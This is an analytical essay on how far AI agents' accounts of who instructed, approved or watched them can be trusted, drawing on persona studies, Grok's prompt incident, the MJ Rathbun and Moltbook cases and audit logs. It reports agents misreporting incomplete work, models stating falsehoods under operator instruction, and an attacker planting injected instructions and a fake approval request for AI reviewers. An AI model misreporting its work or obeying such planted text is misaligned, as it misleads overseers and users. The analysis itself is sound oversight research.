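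But Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and about 75% of its incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report. OpenAI's models show a similar gap between training and results. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, the company trained its models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues scored the agents' ordinary reports, so this result doesn't count against confessions.

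Fable 5's two results may differ because one kind of failure is easier to notice. A failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, which an honest summary has to include. An unread file leaves no message, so the agent has to compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. If that explains the difference, agents should be better at reporting that someone refused approval than at reporting that they never asked for it. The shop's agent would probably admit that the mechanic had pressed "reject" if the harness told it so, but it would be less reliable about admitting that it had published a post without showing anyone.

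Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier models, but is less honest under pressure than other recent models. It more often follows system prompt instructions to state something false if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An operator who wants to appear uninvolved could easily create such a setting by instructing an agent to say "nobody told me to post this", which the agent may judge harmless.

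## How personas and operator instructions shape the account

An operator who wants to look uninvolved can get the agent to give that impression without ordering it to lie. The bicycle shop's owner might add a line to the system prompt that calls the agent "a fully autonomous writer", or one that says it works under close staff supervision. Neither line changes who approved last Friday's post. But if someone asks who checked that post and nothing else in the context window answers the question, the agent will probably base its answer on the owner's line. It wouldn't be lying, because it would be repeating what its operator told it.

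The owner also writes the descriptions of the agent's tools, words the questions to it and decides which replies to publish. The owner can easily pick among replies because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose an agent says "nobody told me to post this" 90% of the time when that is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A single denial then has a likelihood ratio of 18. But an owner who ordered the post and asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one denial to publish, if the replies are independent. An owner who ordered nothing and asks 20 times will almost certainly get one. For a reader who sees only the published denial, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

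### MJ Rathbun's persona file

The persona file that Shambaugh reprints has no line about who runs the agent or which actions need approval. It mentions a user only once, in the instruction to report any edit to the file. Several other lines could still affect how the agent describes its supervision.

| Line in the file | Possible effect on the agent's account |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot. You're important." | The agent is less likely to describe itself as a tool that someone directs |
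| "Stop hedging" | It avoids "I can't tell", which is often the accurate answer |
| "Always figure it out first" | It asks its user less often, so it has fewer approvals to report |
| "Brevity is mandatory" | It gives one sentence, which can't separate an instruction from an approval |
| "Don't leak private shit" | It withholds its operator's name or messages |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | It rewrites the description of itself that later sessions start from |

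These effects are guesses from the wording, and nobody has tested them on this agent. There is slight evidence against the second, because the agent hedged about the file that discourages hedging when it wrote that the file might have been "written for me".

The invitation to rewrite the file could do the most damage to later accounts. The operator says they often sent replies such as "respond how you want". Suppose that after a week of these, the agent had added a line saying that it decides for itself what to publish. In the next session, it would have read that line as a fact about itself, without seeing the messages that prompted it. Like any editable note, the line wouldn't show whether the agent or the operator had written it, so the agent could sincerely describe itself as independent when the idea had come from its operator.

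### What a persona does to simpler facts

Most of the controlled evidence on personas concerns whether models acknowledge being an AI, which is a simpler fact than how they are supervised. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen open-weight models either a neutral prompt or one of four professional personas, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of responses with neutral prompts, but in only 36.2% with a persona. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser persona and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. One model with the neurosurgeon persona described a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

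Diep never asked directly whether the speaker was an AI, so a model could have answered in character without denying that it was one. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested models with direct questions such as "Are you a human?" A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate of honest answers from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the six text models tested. When the system prompt told the models not to say they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may answer honestly more often.

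A persona could influence what an agent says about its supervision more than whether it says it is an AI, because a model learns in training that it is an AI but not who approved last Friday's post. The influence could be weaker if the mechanic's message asking for the post is still in the context window. The agent would then have a specific fact to weigh against a general claim that it is autonomous, and an honest agent would probably report the message.

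Operators can also use system prompts to make accounts more truthful. Diep added single sentences to the neurosurgeon prompt, which had produced acknowledgements in 22.7% of responses in that experiment:

- "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate to 66.6%.
- "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%.
- Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%.

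The first sentence helped some models a lot and made others slightly worse. It also offers little protection against an operator who wants a false answer. When Gausen and colleagues put a similar line before prompts that forbade disclosure, the models still disclosed less than 25% of the time. For an honest operator, such as the owner of a bicycle shop, the comparison suggests naming the specific subject in the instruction. "If someone asks who approved a post, report only what you can see" would probably work better than a general request to be honest.

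Tool descriptions can also change an agent's account. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a task that was secretly impossible. The models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool did nothing, but its description said it would reset the model's "internal processing state to baseline". After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing. The description produced the full effect even when the tool returned a neutral response. Instructing the models to ignore such wording failed to remove the effect in two of the four.

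Nobody can check a model's report of strain against an outside record, so the result doesn't show how agents report approvals. It does suggest an easy way to fake supervision. If an operator connected a tool described as "sends the draft to a human reviewer" but the tool only returned "review complete", an honest agent would report that a human had reviewed the draft.

### The wording of the question

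How a person phrases a question also affects the answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to endorse one of two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. In one version of the test, the models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

Newer models tended to agree less when the user added "right?", but the same models agreed more when the user announced a decision first, so their resistance does not seem to reflect a general suspicion of leading questions. Saying "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had already settled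 on the name.

A recent model might therefore be less likely to agree with an operator who asked "you did this on your own, right?" than with one who began with "I've told everyone you did this on your own". There is no correct name for a cat, though, and an agent that can check its answer against the operator's order should be harder to sway. The wording probably matters most when the agent has nothing to check.

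Even a neutral question may not make the account much more accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they did. For direct questions, the correlation was 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about an AI assistant in general removed most of the understatement, but the answers then seemed to reflect what AI assistants usually do, so they revealed little about the particular model.

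Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In tests reported in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to traits such as inventing citations and promoting itself in 17.5% to 20% of answers, though nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. So an agent's admission that its operator gave an order isn't reliable just because it is embarrassing, and how far to trust it depends on the model.

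### Grok and its makers' instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. When users asked why, Grok wrote that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the genocide claim as real, that this conflicted with its design, and that the problem had since been dealt with (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*).

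CNBC got similar answers from several accounts, in one case by asking "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" By Thursday morning, Grok was denying that it had been programmed to do so. That evening, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on Wednesday. According to the company's statement, reprinted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

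Grok correctly reported on Wednesday that an instruction existed and roughly what it was about, but it may have been wrong about who was behind it. "My creators at xAI" is accurate if it means an employee with access to the prompt, but not if it means the company decided on the change. A model can read an instruction in its prompt but can't tell whether the person who wrote it had permission. xAI described the change as unauthorised, but it had an obvious interest in doing so.

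It's also unclear how Grok arrived at the correct part. In its answers to CNBC, Grok cited posts on X and news reports about its own behaviour, and inferred from them "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". If that was its only evidence, Grok was only repeating a suspicion that the journalists could have read for themselves. Its more detailed explanation to Nolan and Smith may have come from the prompt itself, or it may have been the same guess stated confidently.

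Thursday's denial probably came after xAI had removed the instruction. If so, Grok could have read its new prompt correctly and still given a false impression of the day before. Anyone who asked only on Thursday would have been told that nobody had programmed it to do anything of the kind. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, which would let outsiders read the instructions themselves.

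### Why an operator might prefer one answer

An operator can gain by exaggerating an agent's independence. Shambaugh suggests that MJ Rathbun's operator might have done so for attention, given the excitement around OpenClaw, or out of curiosity, ideology or a wish to provoke. An operator can also avoid blame by claiming that the agent acted alone. Évelyne, the reader of his blog who suspected a human was involved, imagined an operator who was role-playing through the agent and could hide behind the character to take revenge when matplotlib rejected the agent's work.

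Some operators may sincerely exaggerate their agents' independence. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who had configured their own AI companions and understood how the mechanisms worked, but still experienced the companions as independent. One participant had briefly mentioned regretting that she never attended a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked. Participants saw autonomy in choices like this one, even though they had set up the process that made the choices possible. MJ Rathbun's operator had likewise told the agent to set its own reminders, and later wrote that they didn't know why it had decided to attack Shambaugh. That could be an excuse, but it could also be how the operator experienced the episode.

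Publicity and money seem to have influenced the self-description of hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that attacked the automated build systems of public software projects in late February and early March 2026. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reports that the account called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma accepts the description and calls the attacker an autonomous bot. His company, StepSecurity, sells automated defences against such attacks, so the description also suits its business.

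Datadog, a software company that was one of the targets, published its own report, *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. They also treat the attacker as an AI agent, but they present the model's name as something the attacker "claimed". They counted 16 proposed changes, two issues and eight comments from the attacker's account across nine repositories. This activity doesn't show which model produced it or whether a person picked the targets.

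The account also tried to get other companies' AI systems to repeat its claim. In two issues it opened in a Datadog project, it planted instructions for the AI that sorts incoming reports, including one to write a fun story about hackerbot-claw, "the autonomous security research agent". The AI did not follow them. If it had, Datadog's staff might have read the attacker's description of itself in a message from their own system.

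An account called Kai Gritun hid its use of AI. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* relays findings by the security company Socket. Within two weeks of its creation on 1 February 2026, the account had proposed 103 changes to 95 repositories, and maintainers of some well-known projects accepted its work without knowing AI was involved. It then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the accepted changes as credentials. It disclosed that it was an AI only when it wrote to Nolan Lawson, an engineer at Socket.

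Lawson could check that the email had passed the standard sender authentication tests. Those tests help show which mail system sent a message, but not whether a person wrote it, approved it or chose the recipient. Apostol writes that the campaign ran without human intervention, but nothing in the article rules out that a person set the prices and picked the names.

Other operators gain by claiming more supervision than there was. Fedora, a community-built version of Linux, has rules on disclosing AI use and on human oversight, but the news site LinuxSecurity points out that such policies provide no way to verify that a human actually reviewed an AI's suggestion. An operator who wants Fedora or matplotlib to accept its agent's code therefore has a reason to have the agent say "my operator has reviewed this", and runs little risk of being caught. A business might want its agent to say the same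 to reassure customers or satisfy a regulator.

The operator's motive can also change quickly. An operator benefits from seeming closely involved while a project is deciding whether to accept the agent's code, but from seeming uninvolved if the agent later attacks a maintainer. A statement about supervision is therefore somewhat more believable if the agent made it before anyone knew which answer would help the operator.

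### What model makers allow

Under Claude's Constitution, operators can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, also lets developers assign personas. The EU AI Act and California's BOT Act, which Gausen and colleagues discuss, require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. These provisions concern what the user is talking to, so an agent could follow all of them and still give a false account of who approved its work.

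The constitution's general honesty rules seem to forbid Claude from telling a customer that staff checked a post when it knows they didn't. But if the operator writes in the system prompt that staff check every post, Claude can repeat the claim in good faith without knowing whether it is true. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more readily states falsehoods it considers harmless, which suggests that some known falsehoods would reach customers too.

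Claude has refused a stranger's request to fake an approval. In one attack, the hackerbot-claw account replaced a project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions that included posting a false "Approved and ready to merge" comment. Claude Code loaded the file as trusted instructions, but noticed that the file was part of the proposed change under review. It refused and posted a warning for the maintainers. An operator's own file would not arrive in a proposed change, and a request in it to mention staff review would look like ordinary company policy.

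### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have varied an agent's persona and measured the effect on its account of its supervision. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect several hundred records of agents' work for which outside evidence shows who gave instructions, who approved what and who was watching. They would show a model each record under different system prompts: a neutral one, one that calls the agent autonomous, one that calls it human-supervised, and perhaps MJ Rathbun's file. They would ask the same question each time and score the answers against the outside evidence.

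The records would have to be identical because a persona also changes what an agent does. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that a simple persona shifted how much risk agents took, and that the agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision had little to do with how they had compromised. If agents with different personas each did the work afresh, their accounts might differ because their behaviour had differed.

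Some of the records should leave out the answer, so that only "I can't tell" would be correct. Any difference between personas on those records would come from the persona alone. The researchers could also repeat the questions with different wordings, as Parikh did.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for an agent that always gives one answer or the other:

| | Neutral prompt | "You are autonomous" |
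|---|---|---|
| Says "nobody told me to" when nobody did | 90% | 98% |
| Says "nobody told me to" when somebody did | 5% | 49% |
| Likelihood ratio of "nobody told me to" | 18 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio of "somebody told me to" | 9.5 | 25.5 |

In this example, the persona makes the agent's claim of independence nearly worthless as evidence. It also makes an admission more believable, because the agent is admitting to an instruction even though its system prompt discourages that. Readers can use these ratios only if they know the agent's system prompt, and the operator decides whether to publish it.

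## What the timing of an agent's activity reveals

Outsiders can't read the messages between an operator and an agent, but they can often see when the agent acts, as with MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity. The most ambitious attempt to infer supervision from timing concerns Moltbook, a forum exclusively for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this activity humans had prompted.

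### The heartbeat and the gaps between posts

OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that wakes an agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain that the timer fires every 30 minutes by default and that agents joining Moltbook added the forum to their checklists. In its first week, Moltbook instructed agents to check in about every four hours. At each check, an agent could read the feed, post, comment or do nothing.

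Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at fairly even intervals, whereas a human might prompt it at any moment. To measure evenness, Li took the gaps between an account's posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their average. Suppose one agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation about 0.07 hours, which gives a score of about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 20 hours. The average is 5.3 hours and the standard deviation 8.5 hours, so the score is about 1.6.

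Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and treated the rest as unclear. An account that posted at completely random times would score about 1. Li left out comments because an agent may reply as soon as another agent mentions it, regardless of its own schedule.

### Who started the viral posts

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, only 9,838 had the five posts Li required for a score. Among those, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The percentages don't cover the other 82% of accounts.

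Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range, with a score of 0.88. Li could not classify the other two accounts by their timing. Chance alone could easily produce this result, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

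Li nevertheless states as fact that a human prompted the first post about consciousness, which compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. An agent called Dominus apparently wrote that post, judging by a title that Lewis (2026) cites in *Autoreflection*. Lewis found that Dominus published two comments 0.43 seconds apart on the same night, the second 601 characters long. Nobody can type that fast, so software was posting Dominus's comments, though a human could still have asked for the post.

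Dominus also wrote that when it asks its human for direction, the human says "figure it out" or "you decide". Neither its irregular posts nor its rapid comments can show whether that is true.

### Irregular agents that nobody prompted

Lewis argues that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human. An agent may wake off schedule because someone mentioned it, or miss a check because its owner's laptop was off or the owner had run out of credit with the model's provider. It may also check the forum and decide not to post.

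A few invented posting patterns show how such things affect the score:

| Pattern | Score | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts every 4 hours for ten days, except during one 44-hour outage | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every 4 hours for a week, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| An agent checks the forum every 4 hours and posts at a random half of its checks | 0.7 | Unclear |
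| An agent posts every Friday at noon because its owner ordered it to | 0 | Autonomous |
| A human tells an agent what to post at nine every morning | About 0 | Autonomous |

The first two patterns resemble what happened on Moltbook. The forum went offline for days in the middle of the two weeks Li studied, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February it changed its instructions to agents from checking in every four hours to every 30 minutes. Li discards gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for either event.

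The third pattern is a problem for agents that choose when to post. If an agent decides at random whether to post at each check, it must post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5. An agent that posts only when it finds something interesting would rarely count as autonomous.

The last two patterns show the opposite error. The bicycle shop's agent would look autonomous because it was carrying out a standing order on schedule. Li concedes that operators could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but a standing order produces the same regularity without intent to deceive.

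A high score is therefore only limited evidence that someone prompted the agent. Suppose half of the agents that nobody prompts score above 1.0 because of outages, changed schedules and their own choices. Even if every prompted agent also scored above 1.0, the likelihood ratio of a high score would be only 2.

Later studies confirm that irregular accounts can be automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running after 40 days and classed 99 of them as irregular. One of those 99 had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a human to have been doing the posting. The irregularity scores include comments and come from unusually busy accounts, so they don't refute Li's percentages.

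*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flags 66.1% of 174,458 agents as "puppets", mostly for repeating content or for posting in bursts, with posts less than a second apart. It treats such bursts as impossible for agents with a human in between, so its figure is not clear support for Li's 54.8%. An account that posts in a burst and then goes quiet also has uneven gaps between posts, so Li's method could count its timing as a sign of a human while the paper's method counts it as a sign of software.

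### Looking for confirmation

Li had no accounts whose supervision was known, so Li checked the method indirectly against two other signals that "should correlate with human influence". These were content, such as promotional language or reports of finished tasks, and the kind of account each agent's owner had on X.

Neither was associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both cases. Li concludes that the signals capture independent aspects of human involvement. The result could equally mean that the confirmation failed, because if timing and content both tracked human prompting, even imperfectly, accounts that scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. The content measure relied on simple pattern matching, so it may have been too crude to confirm anything.

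Li also grouped posts by meaning and found that some groups of spam came entirely from irregular accounts. One consisted of 118 identical posts. Posting them is consistent with a human wanting attention, but the repetition looks more like a script than like someone prompting an agent 118 times.

### The outage

Li's main validation is the outage that followed when researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. When the forum returned, it had reset every agent's login, so a human had to reconnect each one. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular. Li compares this with 36.9% of accounts overall, although the study's main result puts that share at 54.8%.

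Because every agent needed a human to reconnect it, the order in which the agents returned shows which operators noticed the outage and acted first. Those operators may also have prompted their agents more often. But a fast return is better evidence that an operator was watching an agent than that they were instructing it, because an operator who reads everything an agent posts and never tells it what to write would reconnect it just as quickly.

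The check may also be partly circular. If an account posted before the outage and again soon after, the outage leaves a long gap in its record, and that gap can push its score above 1.0 without any human prompting.

Li gives two incompatible explanations of the restart. One is that human-operated agents returned first, and the other is that heartbeat agents did because they "required no manual reconfiguration". The second contradicts the statement that every agent needed reconnecting. Li gives it alongside a figure of 47.9% autonomous accounts for 3 to 6 February. Both percentages could be right, since they cover different periods, but they can't both support the same account of which agents returned first.

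Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. Lewis cites Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February, when, by Li's start and end times, the forum was offline. Li finished the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

### Influence and impersonation

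People easily misread "human-influenced" as "human". A person who tells an agent to post about consciousness has influenced the post, but the agent still writes it. Lewis, for example, describes Li's irregular accounts as "likely humans", and Li adds to the confusion by calling the viral posts "human performances staged through AI intermediaries". The study that Shambaugh cited about humans posing as bots may have been Li's. If so, it is weaker evidence than he thought that a human was posing as MJ Rathbun.

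However, Li cites a 404 Media investigation which found that Moltbook's exposed backend let people post directly as any agent on the site. A person could write such a post without using a model, and the agent it was attributed to might have had no record of it. The flaw shows that impersonation was possible, but not how often it happened. The coefficient of variation can't identify a forged post, because one extra post only splits one gap between posts into two.

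*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people also ran spam campaigns on Moltbook and got past its checks on whether a poster was an agent. Researchers can therefore go wrong if they assume that the forum's rules are followed. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites platform documentation for the claim that humans can't write posts directly. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, noting that Moltbook doesn't record whether users drafted or edited their agents' posts.

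Much human influence would leave an agent's timing unchanged. An agent could post exactly every four hours and still write about its owner's favourite subjects in its owner's style. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents with distinctive output, and about two-thirds said they changed their agent's setup at least weekly. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents without a public description, which suggests that the resemblance doesn't come only from deliberate configuration.

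### What timing can establish

Timing is more useful for showing that several accounts have the same controller. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the data. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments, which is hard to explain if the accounts were independent. Li infers that one operator was running all four from a script, though their comments were more varied than usual, which could point to several operators.

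Timing can also rule out a human typist. Lewis describes an agent, void_watcher, that published three different replies within about a second, to comments that were about three minutes old. Nobody could have typed the replies that fast or prepared them long before. Such timing rules out only typing by hand, though Lewis says it rules out "human puppeteering". Two minutes before the replies appeared, a person could have told the agent to answer those comments.

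The speed of the attack on Shambaugh is also equally consistent with two explanations. An agent on OpenClaw's default timer could have noticed the rejection at its next half-hourly check, or the operator could have prompted the attack with a one-line order.

Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have revealed when its operator slept. He concluded that the plot probably reflected the habits of American users, because the agent was often replying to other people. An agent that responds to people partly follows their schedule, even if none of them supervises it.

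To measure how reliable a timing score is, researchers need agents whose supervision they already know. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) comes close to providing them. It ran its own agents on Moltbook for a week, woke them every 20 minutes and manually restarted sessions that hit server or rate limits. A restart changes an agent's timing without telling it what to write, so these agents could show how often purely technical interventions make an account look human-influenced. If researchers also prompted some of the agents at recorded times, they could compare the scores of prompted and unprompted agents and calculate the likelihood ratio that Li's study lacks.

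## What logs can show about who decided

A copy of an operator's one-line order to an agent would show that the operator sent it, which the timing of the agent's activity can't. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, and argues that this makes agents in some ways easier to follow than people. How much an outsider can learn from the records depends on who wrote them and who holds them.

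### Five records and their holders

The company that runs the model receives the context window with each request. According to justinhuangcode's *Cron & Heartbeat*, part of a guide to OpenClaw's code, OpenClaw sends the model the system prompt and the session history each time its timer wakes an agent. A single request in the provider's logs can therefore contain the operator's standing instructions and much of what people have typed. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, but some enterprise customers can choose to have none kept.

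The harness's transcript is usually the fullest record, and the operator usually holds it. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* explains that the harness stores the conversation, tool calls and compaction summaries in a database on the machine where it runs. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that the timer's prompt reaches the model as a user message, and that the harness marks the run as automatic only internally. The chat window hides these prompts, but the transcript can keep them. According to justinhuangcode, the harness also tracks whether each input came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. Without that label, an investigator could mistake the timer's prompt for a message from a person.

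Websites and other services keep their own logs, but these cover less. Chan, Ezell and colleagues observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a service provider sees only the requests made to its own service. GitHub's logs can show when a comment arrived and which account posted it, but not what prompted it.

For code, the repository's history is another record, and it is often public. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written contributions that projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. A person may still have checked some of those, because reading an agent's code on one's own screen before submitting it leaves no review on GitHub. Some agents also work through the developer's own account and leave no public sign that an AI was involved.

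Finally, the operator's phone may have a copy of an order in its messages, because OpenClaw can connect to apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp.

| Part of supervision | Provider's request logs | Harness's transcript and logs | Tool and platform logs | Repository history | Operator's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | System prompt, list of tools | The same, plus settings if logged | When someone created the accounts | Old versions of any setup files kept there | Requests to change the setup |
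| Instructing | Messages in the context window | Messages and where they came from | Usually nothing | Public requests to the agent | Typed orders |
| Approving beforehand | Typed approvals and refusals | The same, plus clicks if logged | Approvals that the platform itself requires | Reviews before a change is accepted | Typed approvals |
| Watching | Interruptions | Interruptions, open sessions if logged | Usually nothing | Nothing | Remarks made during the work |
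| Reviewing afterwards | Feedback sent to the agent | The same | Later edits and deletions | Later comments and reversals | Feedback and complaints |

None of the five shows whether the mechanic read a draft before approving it, or whether someone watched the agent work without commenting. They also don't record anything the owner told the mechanic in person.

A missing approval can be hard to interpret too. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for permission. A transcript from an agent running this way would contain no approvals even if its operator had ordered everything it did.

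### The missing messages in the matplotlib case

The harness's transcript for the 30 to 40 minutes between the rejection and the attack would best show whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own or someone told it to. If the transcript was complete and contained only timer prompts, search results and the agent's own output, nobody ordered the attack through the harness in that period.

An investigator would also need the earlier messages, the history of the persona file and the checklist that the timer prompted the agent to read. Shambaugh raised the possibility that someone had started the three-day session by instructing the agent to hit back at anyone who got in its way. Such an instruction would have been hours old by the time of the attack.

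The operator's several model providers might hold copies of some of this, but each received only the requests to its own models. If the operator ordered the attack in the conversation, the provider whose model wrote the post probably received the order, because the harness normally resends the conversation. That provider's logs could prove that there was an order, but they couldn't rule one out. The operator might have planned the attack with another company's model, which then saved a short note for later sessions. In that case, the provider whose model wrote the post would have seen only the note. Ruling out an order would require the logs of every provider, and even those wouldn't cover any model the operator ran at home.

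Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a user could combine systems from different companies into one agent, and that each system might seem too minor to justify monitoring. A malicious user could do this deliberately to avoid detection.

A claim about all of an agent's actions is generally easier to refute than to support. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives three possible verdicts on such a claim. It is contradicted if there is one authenticated exception, and supported if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The same reasoning applies to "Nobody told the agent to attack", which is a claim about every message the agent received. That claim is undecidable on the public evidence, which lacks the message log.

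Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Nobody has said which providers the operator used, but a provider that keeps records for only 30 days would have deleted those of the attack by mid-March. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the public part of the record would survive.

### The email to Rob Pike

A more complete record exists for an email that Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received in December 2025. The email, signed "Claude Opus 4.5", thanked him for his work and made him furious. Some people blamed Anthropic, which was not involved. The email came from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers and a goal, and publishes what they do.

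Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, worked out what had happened. He noticed that the project's replay page loaded what looked like full transcripts, saved everything it loaded, and had Claude Code find the entries about Pike. All four key entries are from 25 December, with times in UTC:

- At 18:37, the agent reported that it had found Pike's email address in the public record of a code change and typed it into Gmail.
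- At 18:39, it had added a subject line.
- At 18:42, it had typed the message but not sent it.
- At 18:43, it reported that it had sent the email and that the number of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59.

The operators had set the day's goal, "Do random acts of kindness". No human appears in Willison's timeline between that goal and the email. The agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning and was considering whom to thank next.

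These entries are the agent's own progress reports, and they aren't perfect. The agent called the day 268 of the project, while the replay page listed it as day 265. But Pike's screenshot of the email supports the agent's account. It shows that the email arrived at 5:43 am, which is 18:43 UTC if his mail program was set to Sydney time.

The operators' response is also consistent with this. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so earlier, when the agents were emailing organisations for a different goal. In November, the project had reported that its Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, mostly to addresses the agents had made up.

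The logs show who decided if we split the decision into parts and look for where each part first appears. The operators set the aim of doing something kind, gave the agents email accounts and let them send messages without review. The choice of Pike and the wording of the email first appear in the agent's output. The same method would work on MJ Rathbun's transcript. "You respond, dont ask me" would make the operator responsible for the lack of approval, and the first mention of attacking Shambaugh would show whose idea the attack was.

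People could still disagree about which part matters most. Willison blamed the operators for letting agents email strangers without human review. The order of events also doesn't prove what caused what. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) acknowledges this about audit trails in general.

The case also depends on Sage having published everything. If someone on the team had privately suggested Pike as a recipient, the public transcript might not show it. That seems unlikely, because Sage had little reason to hide an order to send a thank-you note. An operator accused of ordering an attack would have a much stronger reason to edit the log before releasing it.

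### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry depends on the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

Ojewale and colleagues built an audit trail this way, using a standard hash function, SHA-256. The first entry has no earlier hash to include, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Human approvals get their own entries, which record who decided, why, and what the approval covers.

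Here is a log from the bicycle shop with made-up three-character codes (SHA-256 codes usually appear as 64 characters):

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, mechanic asks for a post on winter tyres | GENESIS | a41 |
| 2 | 10:09, agent finishes a draft | a41 | 7f0 |
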